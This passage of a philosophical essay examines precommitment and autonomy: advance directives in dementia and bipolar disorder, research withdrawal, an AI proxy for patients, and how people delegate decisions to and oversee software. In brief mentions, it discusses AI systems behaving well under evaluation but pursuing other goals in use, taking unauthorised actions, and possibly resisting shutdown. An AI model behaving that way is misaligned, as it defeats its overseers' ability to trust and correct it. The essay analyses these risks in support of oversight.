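The American legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubted that most people have the settled plan for their whole lives that Dworkin described, since many take life as it comes. She also pointed out that when people sign such a document, they know little about what dementia will be like for them. A competent cancer patient who refuses treatment in advance can reconsider as she learns more about her illness, but Margo can't. Dresser used Parfit's work to question whether the earlier Margo had authority over the later one. Her case doesn't depend on that argument, because she also thought society has a duty to protect the patient as she is now, who would lose a life she enjoys.

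Another response is to deny the third step. Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, not merely want them, long after they lose their grasp of their lives as a whole. A patient who still cares about being useful to others might therefore have a claim to autonomy now, though she would need help acting on it.

Suppose instead that Margo had asked for every possible treatment, and now she is terrified of the needles and pulls out her tubes. Few people would hold her down for months to carry out her earlier request. If most people are right about this, a patient's present experience can outweigh her earlier decision, even when she is no longer capable of autonomy. Dworkin's argument shows that giving Margo antibiotics can't count as obeying her, but it doesn't follow that doctors should withhold them.

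Swiss law allows for both Dworkin's and Dresser's views. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* reports that the Swiss civil code requires doctors to follow an advance directive unless it breaks the law or they have reasonable doubts that it reflects the patient's "free will or current wishes". Dworkin would ask whether Margo signed freely, while Dresser would ask what she wants now.

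### Directives for episodes of mental illness

People with bipolar disorder have episodes of mania or depression, but usually recover their judgement in between. Some therefore write self-binding directives, which ask doctors to admit or treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. Unlike Margo, they can look back after the episode and change the instructions.

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses an online survey of people on the charity Bipolar UK's mailing list. Respondents said whether it was a good idea for people to be able to insist that others respect their care plan even if they themselves disagreed with it during an episode. Of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77 per cent) said definitely or probably yes, 120 were undecided, 90 said no and three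 didn't answer.

Of the 565 people who gave usable written reasons, 463 were in favour. Among these supporters, 411 said their thinking became distorted when they were ill. One wrote that the directive "gives back the power to me". Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment sooner. About half of the 65 opponents who gave reasons had practical worries, for example that the directive would go out of date. Two in five said their thinking during an episode could still be valid, and the same number thought overruling it would be disrespectful or breach their rights. One of them enjoyed mania and said it moved life on in ways that hospital could not.

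Experience of compulsory detention did not seem to turn people against the idea, since 36 per cent of the supporters who gave reasons had been detained, compared with 25 per cent of the opponents. But fewer than 6 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, and most of those who gave reasons were well-educated white British women. The question also began by saying that "some people think" such a statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. And it asked about care plans in general, so some people may have been thinking of refusing treatment rather than requesting it.

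Scholars are more divided. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 academic articles and found that autonomy was the most common reason given both for and against the directives. Thirty-eight articles mentioned the claim that the directives promote autonomy, and 26 mentioned the claim that they diminish it. The review counted a reason even when the article rejected it, so these figures show how many articles discussed each claim, not how many accepted it. Some articles compared the directives to Mill's slavery contract. The comparison is weak because a patient regains her liberty when she recovers, while the slave gives his up permanently.

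Timing is a more serious difficulty. A directive does the most good at the start of an episode, before the person has spent their savings or lost their job. But at that stage they may still be capable of deciding for themselves, and doctors who overrule them would be choosing one competent decision over another. Most of the people in the survey seemed to assume that nobody would use the directive until the person had lost that capacity.

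Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, according to van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in an article with the same title, set out the current rules. An independent doctor must confirm that the person has capacity when they write the directive. The directive must describe the treatment, the circumstances in which it should start, the longest time it may last and the conditions for stopping it. These safeguards are sensible, but getting legal permission to act on a directive can take more than four weeks, which undermines the aim of acting early.

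*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, February 2026) is the first published case report of somebody using such a directive. It describes "Jessica", an English widow in her fifties with two dependent children. She had been in hospital four times, once under compulsion, and wanted prompt admission in any future episode so that she wouldn't lose a new job. Her directive isn't binding under English law, but it can inform the professionals who decide whether to detain her. It therefore described how she behaves when she can no longer make decisions about her care. She told the researchers that when manic she is agitated, "a little bit shouty" and uninhibited.

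She also said that she stops taking one of her drugs during mania because it makes her gain weight. Many mentally healthy people would refuse a drug for that reason, so the refusal alone doesn't show that she has lost capacity. Doctors need to know that she cares much less about weight gain when she is well, and she can tell them in her directive.

The researchers conclude that Jessica's experience supports self-binding directives as a way to increase autonomy. But hers is only one case, and she was keen to publicise the idea. Even if most patients later approved of their treatment, their approval wouldn't have authorised it at the time. Witmer-Rich finds that consent after the event carries almost no weight in criminal law, since by then the person can no longer control what happens. Later approval is still useful evidence when the person decides whether to sign a directive again.

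### Whether research participants can promise to stay

Volunteers in medical research normally remain competent throughout a study, so lost capacity can't justify holding them to a promise to stay in it. Under research codes such as the Declaration of Helsinki, participants may withdraw at any time. In *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* (2008), the philosopher Eric Chwang argued that people should sometimes be able to give up this right. He used the word "alienable", but his proposal is closer to a waiver in the strong sense, because a volunteer who gave up the right for one study could still refuse to join the next.

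Chwang began from the presumption that people may give up their rights, since forbidding them to do so for their own good is paternalistic. He then considered whether research might be an exception because a researcher might exploit the volunteer, the study might involve intimate access to their body, or its effects might be irreversible. He thought that none of these justified an exception, because people may consent to other things that have the same features. He also thought that the usual objection to slavery contracts did not apply, since a volunteer gives up only a small part of their future freedom.

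Terrance McConnell defended the opposite conclusion in *The Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* (2010). A good reason for his view is that researchers run trials because they don't yet know what a treatment will do, so a volunteer who waives the right to leave agrees to put up with effects that nobody can describe. Enforcing the waiver might also mean holding down a competent adult who refuses and putting a needle in their arm. A surgeon can't do that to a patient who changes her mind before an operation, even though the operation is meant to help her.

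Chwang could answer that a waiver needn't lead to force. A study could pay a large bonus to those who finish, much as a contract can make it expensive for Mira to leave. But the volunteer would then keep the right to withdraw, and would only lose the bonus by using it. In another kind of study, researchers deliberately infect volunteers and keep them in quarantine. If a volunteer wants to leave while infectious, the danger to other people may be a good reason to stop them. Husak's point about the crew applies here, since that danger would justify keeping the volunteer in even without a waiver.

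Chwang's general argument shows that being a right over one's own body does not by itself make the right to withdraw inalienable. McConnell's conclusion still seems better as a rule for trials, because a waiver would make a difference mostly when somebody would have to use force on a competent person.

### An AI agent that speaks for a patient

Directives can't cover everything, so many people also choose a proxy to decide for them if they lose capacity. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent might do this job. The researchers recruited 15 people in Singapore aged 40 or over, six of whom couldn't name anyone they trusted to act for them. In four workshops, the participants told the agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, what they valued in daily life and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. For each of five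 scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, they then decided whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart. They saw what the agent recommended and why only after choosing, and their feedback shaped its next recommendation.

Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (87 per cent), but its recommendation matched their own first choice in only 56 (75 per cent). In nine of those 65 cases, it recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, and they accepted its recommendation after reading its reasons. Sim and colleagues cite research in which human proxies got patients' wishes wrong about a third of the time. The two figures come from different tests, so the agent's slightly better score may not mean it is more accurate than human proxies.

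A simple rule that ignored everyone's values would have done almost as well. Recommending resuscitation in the two scenarios with the better outlook, and no resuscitation in the other three, would have matched 53 of the participants' 75 choices. Knowing their values therefore added little in this small study. The nine changes of mind are also hard to interpret. The agent may have helped people see what they really wanted, as one woman felt when she said it gave her words for her feelings, or it may have persuaded them. In either case, an agent that can bring people to agree with its recommendations will score well on agreement.

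Some participants wanted the agent to defend their wishes against their families. One man remembered that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but he had panicked and told the doctor the wrong thing. Others thought a human should always make the final decision. The researchers favour an agent that presents and argues for the patient's wishes but doesn't make the final decision.

Everyone in the study could still tell the agent that it was wrong. A real proxy takes over when its principal no longer can. Once Ana has lost capacity, she can't take back control of her decisions, so her proxy, whether her sister or a program, is no longer strictly her delegate. She has precommitted herself to whatever the proxy decides.

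If Ana's proxy is her sister, Ana has bound herself to someone who can notice things neither of them expected. The young Russian asked his wife not to consent to revoking his document, but she could still consent if she learned that it would ruin the peasants. A sister who sees that Ana is as happy as Margo can ask whether the directive was meant for such a case. An AI agent trained on Ana's earlier values may have no information about her present mood, or may give it whatever weight its designers chose. It won't panic or want her money, but the company that runs it may have its own interests.

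Software can also change after its principal can no longer check it. A written directive stays the same, but a supplier may replace the model behind an agent, and the new model may draw different conclusions from the same answers. One participant said her confidence would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested the agent, but she could not test it again after losing capacity. Someone else would have to be able to question the agent and, if necessary, switch it off. This would partly defeat the agent's purpose for the six people who had nobody to name, unless a hospital or public guardian took on the task.

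### Testing Ana's directive

Precommitment serves a person's autonomy when it carries out their considered decision during a period in which they can't make one, and gives control back when they can. It is harder to defend when, as with the young Russian, it merely protects one competent decision from another. For a directive about medical treatment, this suggests five conditions:

| Condition | Ana's directive as it stands | What she should add |
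|---|---|---|
| She understands what she is deciding about | Met if she has had the illness before | Advice from a doctor and from people who have had it |
| It applies only once she has lost capacity | Partly met, since nobody in particular has to check | An assessment by an independent doctor, using signs that she describes |
| It has limits | Not met, since it lasts as long as the illness clouds her judgement | Named treatments, a maximum period and reasons to stop |
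| She can revise it while she is well | Met | A date each year for rereading it |
| Someone can end it if it goes badly | Met only if she recovers | A person with authority to set it aside |

If Ana has bipolar disorder, these additions would make her directive a good use of her autonomy. She can base it on past episodes, and after each new one she can decide whether to keep it. Doctors may then overrule her objections during an episode, because she made the decision herself and can change it afterward.

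If the illness is dementia, she will probably never reread the directive once it applies, so the last condition matters much more. Her earlier wishes still deserve great weight, especially when she has no clear wish by then or when following them spares her a treatment that frightens her. But she should authorize somebody who knows her well to set the directive aside if she turns out to enjoy a life she expected to hate.

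## When a person may let a machine decide

Ana's directive takes effect only once she can't judge for herself. The software that pays her bills and invests her savings works while she is well, and she could review its decisions whenever she liked. In *Computers in control* (1999), Kuflik asked on what terms people may leave decisions to a machine. He used "autonomy" to mean the actual condition of governing one's own life, and especially a "higher-order control" over its moral quality. A person can keep this control without thinking about it all the time, by staying alert to signs that something has gone wrong and occasionally reviewing the whole arrangement.

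### Six meanings of "responsible"

People often call a computer responsible for running trains or approving loans. Kuflik distinguished six things the word could mean. Suppose a hospital program sets drug doses and gives a patient too much. The program is causally responsible, as a gale is for a fallen tree. It is also responsible in the sense that setting doses is its function. But it isn't accountable. An accountable person can give her reasons when asked, weigh objections she hadn't considered, apologise and make amends. Only someone accountable can act responsibly or irresponsibly, in the sense that earns praise or blame. A pharmacist whose job is to set doses has role responsibility, which combines a function with accountability. Whoever checks the program's work, and can correct or suspend it, has oversight responsibility.

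Kuflik argued that accountable people who give a machine a function of this kind may never completely give up oversight of it. He objected just as much to giving irrevocable authority to another human being, so his view didn't rest on a low opinion of machines. He also thought it would be a prejudice, akin to racism, to say that a computer could never be accountable because of what it is made of.

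Kuflik also held that computers only carry out earlier human decisions about how to decide. The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, had been more willing to say that computers decide things themselves, since a draughts program looks ahead, compares positions and picks a move. Moor later pointed out to Kuflik that programs can develop beyond what their programmers wrote. Kuflik replied that the people who made a program that can change are still responsible for what it becomes. This is harder to accept now that engineers train many systems on examples and never write down the rules the systems end up using. Still, people have more reason to keep watching a system they release if nobody wrote its rules.

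### Fallible builders

Kuflik granted that a computer might be more reliable than the best human at a given task, but he doubted that people could ever have good reason to think they had built one that made no mistakes. In one example he quoted, analysts found 38 million possible paths through a 100-line piece of software, and valid inputs could lead down 500,000 of them. Nobody could test them all. Small mistakes can also have serious effects. One wrong character in a control program sent the rocket carrying the Mariner I spacecraft off course, and controllers had to destroy it.

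Engineers sometimes ask separate teams to write the same program and then follow the majority result. This helps less than one would hope, because different programmers tend to make the same mistakes. A program can also do exactly what its designers asked and still be wrong. In October 1960 an American warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Its radar in Greenland had picked up the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying the system's behaviour.

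These examples are old, and software testing has changed a good deal since. They show why someone should be ready to intervene, though not that a person would have done better. In Texas, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave a 66-year-old patient a fatal overdose after its operator corrected a mistyped command. When the patient cried out, a technician said the machine couldn't have burned him. Kuflik thought the staff should have listened to the patient and been ready to switch the machine off, but he didn't conclude that they should have given the treatment by hand.

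### Advice, commands and traffic lights

According to Raz's normal justification thesis, whoever helps people follow reason better than they would alone has authority over them. The thesis is about directives, but most software only gives advice. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr 2019) uses Raz's distinction between a theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, and a practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A program that reports the safe dose of a drug can only be a theoretical authority.

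Some machines seem to give orders. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), an article on generative AI and lawmaking, sets out two practical abilities that Raz thought an authority needs. It must be able to communicate its directives to the people they are meant for, and those people must be able to tell what it has directed without weighing the reasons again. A software-controlled traffic light meets both requirements, since a driver can see that it is red without asking why. A chatbot that lists the points for and against an operation doesn't meet the second, because the patient still has to weigh them. But even the traffic light has no authority of its own. Drivers must stop because the law requires it, and public officials answer for how the lights work.

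Advice needs less justification than an order, because people are free to ignore advice. The political philosopher David Estlund has warned against the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that people who know better are therefore entitled to rule. Ana doesn't make this mistake when she follows her software's advice about funds. She only needs to know whether she will choose better with the advice than without it. Software can pass that test, because the adviser doesn't have to be human or understand what it is advising about.

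Whether software passes Raz's test depends on the person and the subject. Suppose Ana has 100 investment decisions to make, 90 of them routine and 10 unusual, such as what to do with shares from her employer. The software would get 3 routine and 5 unusual decisions wrong, or 8 in all. Ana alone would get 9 routine and 2 unusual decisions wrong, or 11 in all. She does better by always following the software than by ignoring it, but there would be only 3 + 2 = 5 errors if she followed it on the routine decisions and made the unusual ones herself. So the software passes the test only for the routine decisions, which its overall error rate of 8 per cent does not show.

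Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems already count as epistemic authorities, meaning that they are much better placed than the user to know about some subject. He rejects the view that their verdicts should replace the user's own reasons, and thinks the familiar objections to replacement are stronger for AI. A human expert hesitates, contradicts herself or admits to being unsure, but a system may give a wrong answer in the same manner as a right one. Users may also assume that such a successful system must have considered whatever they know. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis has no reasoning left.

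In Lange's view, the user should add the system's output to her other evidence. She should withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations: the question is outside the area in which the system has been tested, there are signs of bias or repeated error, a comparably reliable human or machine disagrees, or she has information that the system probably didn't take into account. Otherwise she defers. This view is closer to Raz's than Lange suggests, because when none of the four applies, the user's own hunches don't affect her conclusion. That is a good thing, since Ana lost by overriding her human adviser whenever she disagreed with him. Lange's list is the useful part of his proposal because a user can often check whether any of the four applies without redoing the system's work. Had Ana followed it, she would have kept the decision about her employer's shares.

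### The gift and the crossword

The independence condition leaves to a person the decisions where deciding for herself matters more than deciding well. Kuflik described two clear cases, though not in Raz's terms. In one, a program called "Gift-Perfect" has detailed information about a user's family and friends. When she enters that she needs a birthday present for her mother, the program works out what would please her mother most, orders it and pays. In the other, a program solves the daily crossword faster and more accurately than its owner could. Both programs produce excellent results, but people do crosswords for the sake of doing them, and a present is partly a sign that the giver has been thinking about the recipient.

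Effort alone doesn't make a present valuable. Kuflik also imagines a man who goes to great trouble over a gift that only he would enjoy, with hardly a thought for the other person. This suggests that Ana may ask a program for ideas, as she might ask her sister, provided she then thinks about which one her mother would like. The reason for choosing a gift also matters. A firm that sends 400 customers a calendar every December loses nothing by letting software pick it.

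Moor put results first and rejected the rule that computers should never make decisions that people want to make, because a program that was much better at some medical decisions could save many lives. But he thought computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or which should come first. He considered this exception small because people rarely change their basic goals, but it is larger than he thought. Ana's software can't invest her savings without a setting for how much risk she will accept for a given return, and a program that sets doses of painkiller needs a setting for how much pain a patient would accept to stay awake for visitors. If the user doesn't choose these settings, the software uses defaults. These are the decisions that the independence condition most clearly leaves to the person, and they are easy to miss because they may appear only as a slider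 on a settings page.

Another weakness of the condition is that it tests one decision at a time, while a person may use many systems. Ana may not care who picks her dinner, her route to work or the next book she reads. She could hand over each of these without loss and still end up doing very little for herself. James Lenman's *On Becoming Redundant or What Computers Shouldn't Do* (2001; reprinted in Weckert's *Computer Ethics*, 2007) describes machines taking over composing, then science, then conversation, with each change seeming convenient at the time. Lenman argues that this goes wrong because people need to help meet their own and one another's needs, as well as have those needs met. If he is right, a person should sometimes ask how much she has handed over in total.

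### Whether software has a will

Garnett objected to the Deferential Wife's way of life because she treats her husband's wanting something as a weighty reason to do it. People disagree about whether any AI system wants anything. If Ana's software doesn't, she can't be deferring to its will. She follows it as a patient follows a doctor whose judgement he trusts, and Garnett did not object to that.

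But a company can change its software. Suppose it now favours funds that pay the company a commission. Ana keeps following the recommendations, which look the same as before. The patient whose doctor had a vendetta could tell the doctor's judgement from her will because he had seen her email. Ana sees only the recommendation, so she can't separate the company's financial interests from the analysis.

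Even so, Ana isn't deferential in Garnett's sense. She doesn't care what the company wants, and would stop using the software if she knew. His earlier account of autonomy fits her better. In *The Autonomous Life*, he says that a person is autonomous to the extent that it is difficult for others to subject her to their wills. On that account, Ana loses some autonomy as soon as the company can steer her without her noticing, even if it never does. How much she loses depends on how much money the software controls, how easily she could find out about a change, and how hard it would be to switch to a rival.

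A crooked financial adviser could do the same to her. The main difference is scale, since he has perhaps a hundred clients, while a company can change the advice it gives to millions of people in an afternoon. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes private firms that already set rules on this scale about what people may say and what they get to see, outside the institutions whose authority the public recognises. It warns of "governance by no one". That phrase is slightly misleading in Ana's case, because somebody at the company did decide to change the settings, though she doesn't know who it was or that it happened. If the company told her about every significant change, and kept the old version running until she agreed to the new one, most of Garnett's earlier worry would disappear.

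### Checking decisions and checking systems

A person can keep control over software by approving each decision before it takes effect. This is worthwhile for a house purchase, but it defeats the purpose of software that makes a thousand small decisions a year, because checking each one for five minutes would take 83 hours a year. Checking also gets worse with repetition. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* discusses the long-standing concern that people who supervise computers become complacent or rely on them too heavily. An approval that someone gives without looking may be worse than no approval, because it makes the decision appear to be their own. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* warns that when a system can harm people, users who see it as a legitimate authority may feel that what happens isn't really their doing.

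Kuflik distinguished two other kinds of control. Situational override is the power to reverse a particular decision. Background oversight is the duty to review from time to time whether the machine should keep its role, and to take the role away if it shouldn't. He illustrated the first with an aircraft on automatic pilot. A pilot shouldn't take over just because he thinks he could save 5 per cent of the fuel, since the computer is usually better at flying. But he obviously should if the plane is heading for a mountain. A computer can be more reliable than a pilot overall but less reliable in a few situations that people can easily recognise. The controls could require two crew members to agree to an override, in case a pilot is hallucinating.

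Even the power to override a machine sometimes does more harm than good. Moor imagined computer-driven cars that reduced road deaths except when passengers took the controls, and he thought there would then be a strong case for not letting passengers do so. Kuflik could accept that, because the people who allowed the cars onto the road could still study the accident figures and withdraw the cars. On his view, people may sometimes give up situational override, but never background oversight.

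Ana could exercise background oversight by auditing the software. Suppose it is expected to err in 8 per cent of cases. Every few months she draws 50 of its recent decisions at random and works out, with help if she needs it, which were mistakes. She should expect about 4. If the software has drifted and now errs in 30 per cent of cases, she should expect about 15. Chance will move these numbers up and down, so she needs a threshold for investigating, say 9 or more mistakes.

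| True error rate | Errors to expect in 50 decisions | Chance of finding nine or more |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4 | 2% |
| 12% | 6 | 14% |
| 20% | 10 | 69% |
| 30% | 15 | 98% |

At five minutes per decision, the audit takes her about four hours. It will almost certainly detect the drift to 30 per cent, and it will rarely raise a false alarm. It is poor at detecting smaller changes. If the error rate rises from 8 to 12 per cent, the software makes 50 per cent more mistakes, but a single audit will miss the change about six times out of seven. To detect it more reliably, she would need to check more decisions or combine the results of several audits.

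### What the audit leaves out

A sample of 50 decisions is almost useless for catching rare disasters. If one decision in a thousand would empty Ana's account, the sample has only about a 5 per cent chance of including one. A spending limit protects her much better, because it works whether or not anyone has found the fault.

Some mistakes also can't be observed. A bank that audits its lending software can see which borrowers failed to repay, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. The auditor also needs correct answers that don't come from the system being audited. If Ana compares the software's choices with a newspaper column that the same company's software wrote, the two may agree perfectly and both be wrong.

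Errors of value are harder still, because there may be no agreed answer to compare with. Moor distinguished decisions under clear standards, such as which horse will win a race, from decisions under fuzzy ones, such as which career to follow. A tipster who keeps picking winners doesn't need to explain his choices, but a professor's reasons for his grades have to be examined because nobody can count the "correct" ones. Experts judged the recommendations of MYCIN, an early medical program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections, acceptable in 75 per cent of cases. The other 25 per cent weren't all plain mistakes, since experts sometimes disagreed about the right treatment.

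MYCIN could show which of its about 200 rules it had used. A language model can write a persuasive justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer, so Moor's method of checking the reasons is less dependable with language models than it was with MYCIN.

Suppose Ana's software also handles requests for money, and refuses every loan to a friend or relative because such loans are seldom repaid on time. An auditor who checks whether each refusal protected her savings will mark them all correct, even though Ana would have lent her sister £300 for a funeral. The software has made no error in calculation, so checking ten times as many refusals would give the same result. An outside accountant can't notice for Ana what kind of person the software is making her, but she might find out by reading the refusals in one sitting and asking whether she would have been glad to sign them.

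An audit of results can also miss a delegate that goes beyond its instructions. An estate agent who sells Ana's furniture along with her flat has exceeded his authority, even if he gets a good price for it. Similarly, an AI model that does its tasks well but sometimes takes actions nobody authorised would be a bad delegate. So the auditor should check separately whether each decision was the system's to make, and shouldn't treat 8 per cent as a tolerable rate of overstepping.

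If the company then held the model back, background oversight would have worked before any customer was at risk. But the company can run tests that no customer could, so Ana would have to rely on the company to look for the problem and act on what it found.

### When nobody can judge the work

All this assumes that somebody can recognise a mistake. If a system becomes so much better than Ana that she can't tell its good decisions from its bad ones, her duty to review it may be pointless, because she could read the log every month and learn nothing from it.

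Kuflik partly answered this by arguing that people who were qualified to judge a system reliable when they gave it a role must also be qualified to judge it later, unless their own faculties have declined. If Ana never had any way of judging the software, she had no good reason to trust it in the first place. But people's skills decline when they stop using them, which Lange calls expertise atrophy. Kuflik himself quoted an engineer's warning that designers who leave their calculations to a computer lose their feel for a structure, and so don't notice when the numbers are absurd. The system may also improve until the methods people once used to test it no longer work.

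Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, presses the objection furthest. He tests a superintelligent system with some limited power of government against six standards, including accountability, correctability and limits on its scope, and finds that it fails four. Better institutions might fix two of the failures. The other two seem to him to need new theory: citizens couldn't follow the reasons for decisions that bind them, and they could never effectively contest the decisions of something so much more capable than they are. Delegation to a central bank works because the legislature can monitor the bank and take its powers back. A superintelligent system might reverse that relationship, because it would understand the legislature far better than the legislature understood it.

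Rost is discussing a much greater handover than Ana's, to a system that doesn't exist, but one of his points applies at any scale. People usually rely on several safeguards, hoping that if one fails another will hold. But if all the safeguards depend on somebody's ability to tell good work from bad, they will fail together when that ability is lacking.

One reply is that the person needn't judge the work herself. Nadia couldn't check her engineer's calculations, but she could pay another engineer to. For a system that makes the same kind of decisions as human experts, outside auditors are probably the best protection, as long as the company doesn't choose them or pick the cases they see. If the auditors can't judge the system's decisions either, they might use a second AI system to check the first. If each system errs in 8 per cent of cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong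 in only 0.64 per cent of cases. But if the second system also errs in half of the cases where the first does, both will be wrong in 4 per cent, about six times as many. The experiments on separately written programs suggest that shared errors are likely, especially when both systems were trained on similar material.

Another reply is that people can judge results without understanding how anyone achieved them. Rooksby (2009) discusses "epistemic enslavement", the condition of people who have to rely on an expert system because they can't test its conclusions themselves. She argues that it is very common and doesn't automatically destroy a person's intellectual or moral autonomy. This seems right, since passengers can't check a pilot's decisions but still govern their own lives well enough. Moor's tipster is in the same position as the pilot, because people can judge him by his record.

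Track records work best when results come quickly and anyone can recognise them. Ana won't know for thirty years whether her pension plan was a good one, which is too late for the record to help her. A record is also weak evidence of how a new version of the software will perform, or how the software will perform in a kind of market where it hasn't been used. Rost cites research on a more troubling possibility, that a system might behave well while people are evaluating it and pursue other goals once it is in use. A good record would then be evidence only of how the system behaves under observation.

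The last reply is that Ana doesn't need to understand the software to stop it. She can switch it off because she is uneasy, or for no reason, as she could dismiss a human adviser. Kuflik's principle requires this protection most clearly, but she still has to know when to use it. If she has forgotten how to manage her money, or the company holds all her records, she may also keep the software running long after she has begun to doubt it. Rost notes that it is an open research question whether engineers can guarantee the power to stop a system that is capable enough to resist.

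Ana can reduce the first problem by having the software's authority expire every year unless she renews it. She then needs a reason to continue, and can end the arrangement without first finding a mistake. If she can't say what has gone well, or name someone independent who can, she lets it lapse. She might also manage her own money for one month a year so that she could take over if she had to. She may come to renew out of habit, but it is easier to take a decision seriously once a year than every day.

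For some decisions, there may be no auditor, record or trial period that would let people tell when to stop relying on a machine. Kuflik's principle gives people a reason to keep those decisions, or to hand over only the ones whose effects they can undo. That could be hard to follow when a patient has a tumour that no doctor knows how to treat. She may have a better chance with a system that nobody understands, and it would be cruel to refuse her. But she can agree to one course of treatment at a time, and scans will show within a few months whether the tumour is shrinking.

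## What people hand over to AI systems and what they keep under review

Kuflik holds that people may leave a great many decisions to machines as long as they keep reviewing whether the machines should be trusted with them. Evidence on whether people do this comes from surveys of what they say they would hand over, and from chat records and experiments, which show some of what they actually do. The autonomy at stake is the condition of actually governing one's own life, which a person can lose without losing any of her rights.

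### What people say they would delegate

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, and showed each respondent one random scenario from each area. Respondents said how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Of the 2,601 answers, about 15 per cent were "the entire amount" and 16 per cent were "none".

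On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), people wanted to hand over the most in travel, with an average of 2.40, and in communication, with 2.37. Communication included drafting messages, translating and booking appointments. They wanted to hand over the least in mental health and emotional support, where the average was 1.51 and 32 per cent of answers were "none". People were divided over money, where 17 per cent of answers were "all" and 19 per cent were "none".

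This fits Raz's independence condition fairly well, because most people care less about choosing their own flights than about working through their own grief. The fit is worse within each area. After adjusting for area, trust and other factors, the researchers found that people who thought a task affected their long-term wellbeing or identity were no less willing to hand it over. But the question combined wellbeing and identity, and people often want an expert to handle things that affect their wellbeing but may not want one to handle things that affect their identity. Trust in the AI mattered much more, and each extra point on a five-point scale of trust went with about half a point more delegation.

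Respondents who wanted any AI involvement also described how the system should do the task. Some wanted to make the final decision themselves. One wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another would let AI adjust a health routine but wanted to approve major changes. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and people keep control of the important steps.

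Their figures give this conclusion only modest support. Of the 2,156 answers they could classify, 8.8 per cent explicitly mentioned review, approval, choice or a power to override. Two thirds asked for help or collaboration, but a person can collaborate on a task without making the final decision. Nobody asked respondents directly about their power to overrule the system, and perhaps many took it for granted. If so, they might not think to check whether a particular agent gives them that power.

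All these answers concern imaginary agents. The respondents may also have known more about AI than most people, since 88 per cent called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable.

### What people hand over in conversation

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Claude models rated the conversations, partly to protect users' privacy.

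The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript seldom reveals what somebody's values are, so they mainly rated the potential for each of these to happen. Their scale for beliefs runs from accurate information to an AI that confirms delusions or makes things up. The other two scales measure how much the user hands over:

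| Level | Judgements of right and wrong | Decisions and actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user work out her own values | The user stays in full control, and the AI helps only with her goals or with minor and technical tasks |
| Mild | She occasionally asks what it thinks but keeps her authority | She asks for input, and sometimes for direction on small decisions |
| Moderate | She regularly asks it to judge, for example whether she is a good person | She regularly hands over some significant decisions |
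| Severe | She systematically leaves moral judgement to it | She hands over many decisions in many parts of her life |

Severe ratings were rare. They were most common for beliefs, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, though both were above one in 10,000. Moderate ratings were more frequent. The researchers' closer study of actions drew on 13,172 conversations rated moderate or severe, which would be just under 0.9 per cent of the whole sample.

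About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one moderate or severe rating, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. In one group of conversations, the AI wrote complete romantic messages and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. These messages have the same problem as the birthday present that Kuflik's program chose.

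A few users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday choices. This resembles Ana's contract of obedience, except that some of it was role play and any of these users could end the conversation.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted or made judgments against their own values. The method partly explains this lower share, because these cases were often identified by expressions of regret. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief were still more satisfied than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

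Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If so, a follower of Gerald Dworkin might see nothing wrong with that. But a thumbs up at the end of a chat shows only that the user was pleased at the time, not that she had considered whether she wanted to be led.

The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a person from one to the next or see what she did afterwards. A woman who asks for a message to her brother, talks it over with a friend and rewrites it may look the same in the transcript as one who sends it without reading it. The researchers found signs of people acting against their own values in only 0.018 per cent of conversations, which they consider a minimum because someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never go back and say so. In one check, over 95 per cent of the model's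 ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

In the survey, Americans said they wanted the least automation in mental health, yet in Claude conversations that showed strong emotional attachment, users most often gave the AI the role of a substitute therapist. This contrast shows that a survey average is a poor guide to what the most reliant users do. Such conversations are rare, however, and the two studies involved different people, so the contrast doesn't show that anyone says one thing and does another.

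### Whether people check the answers

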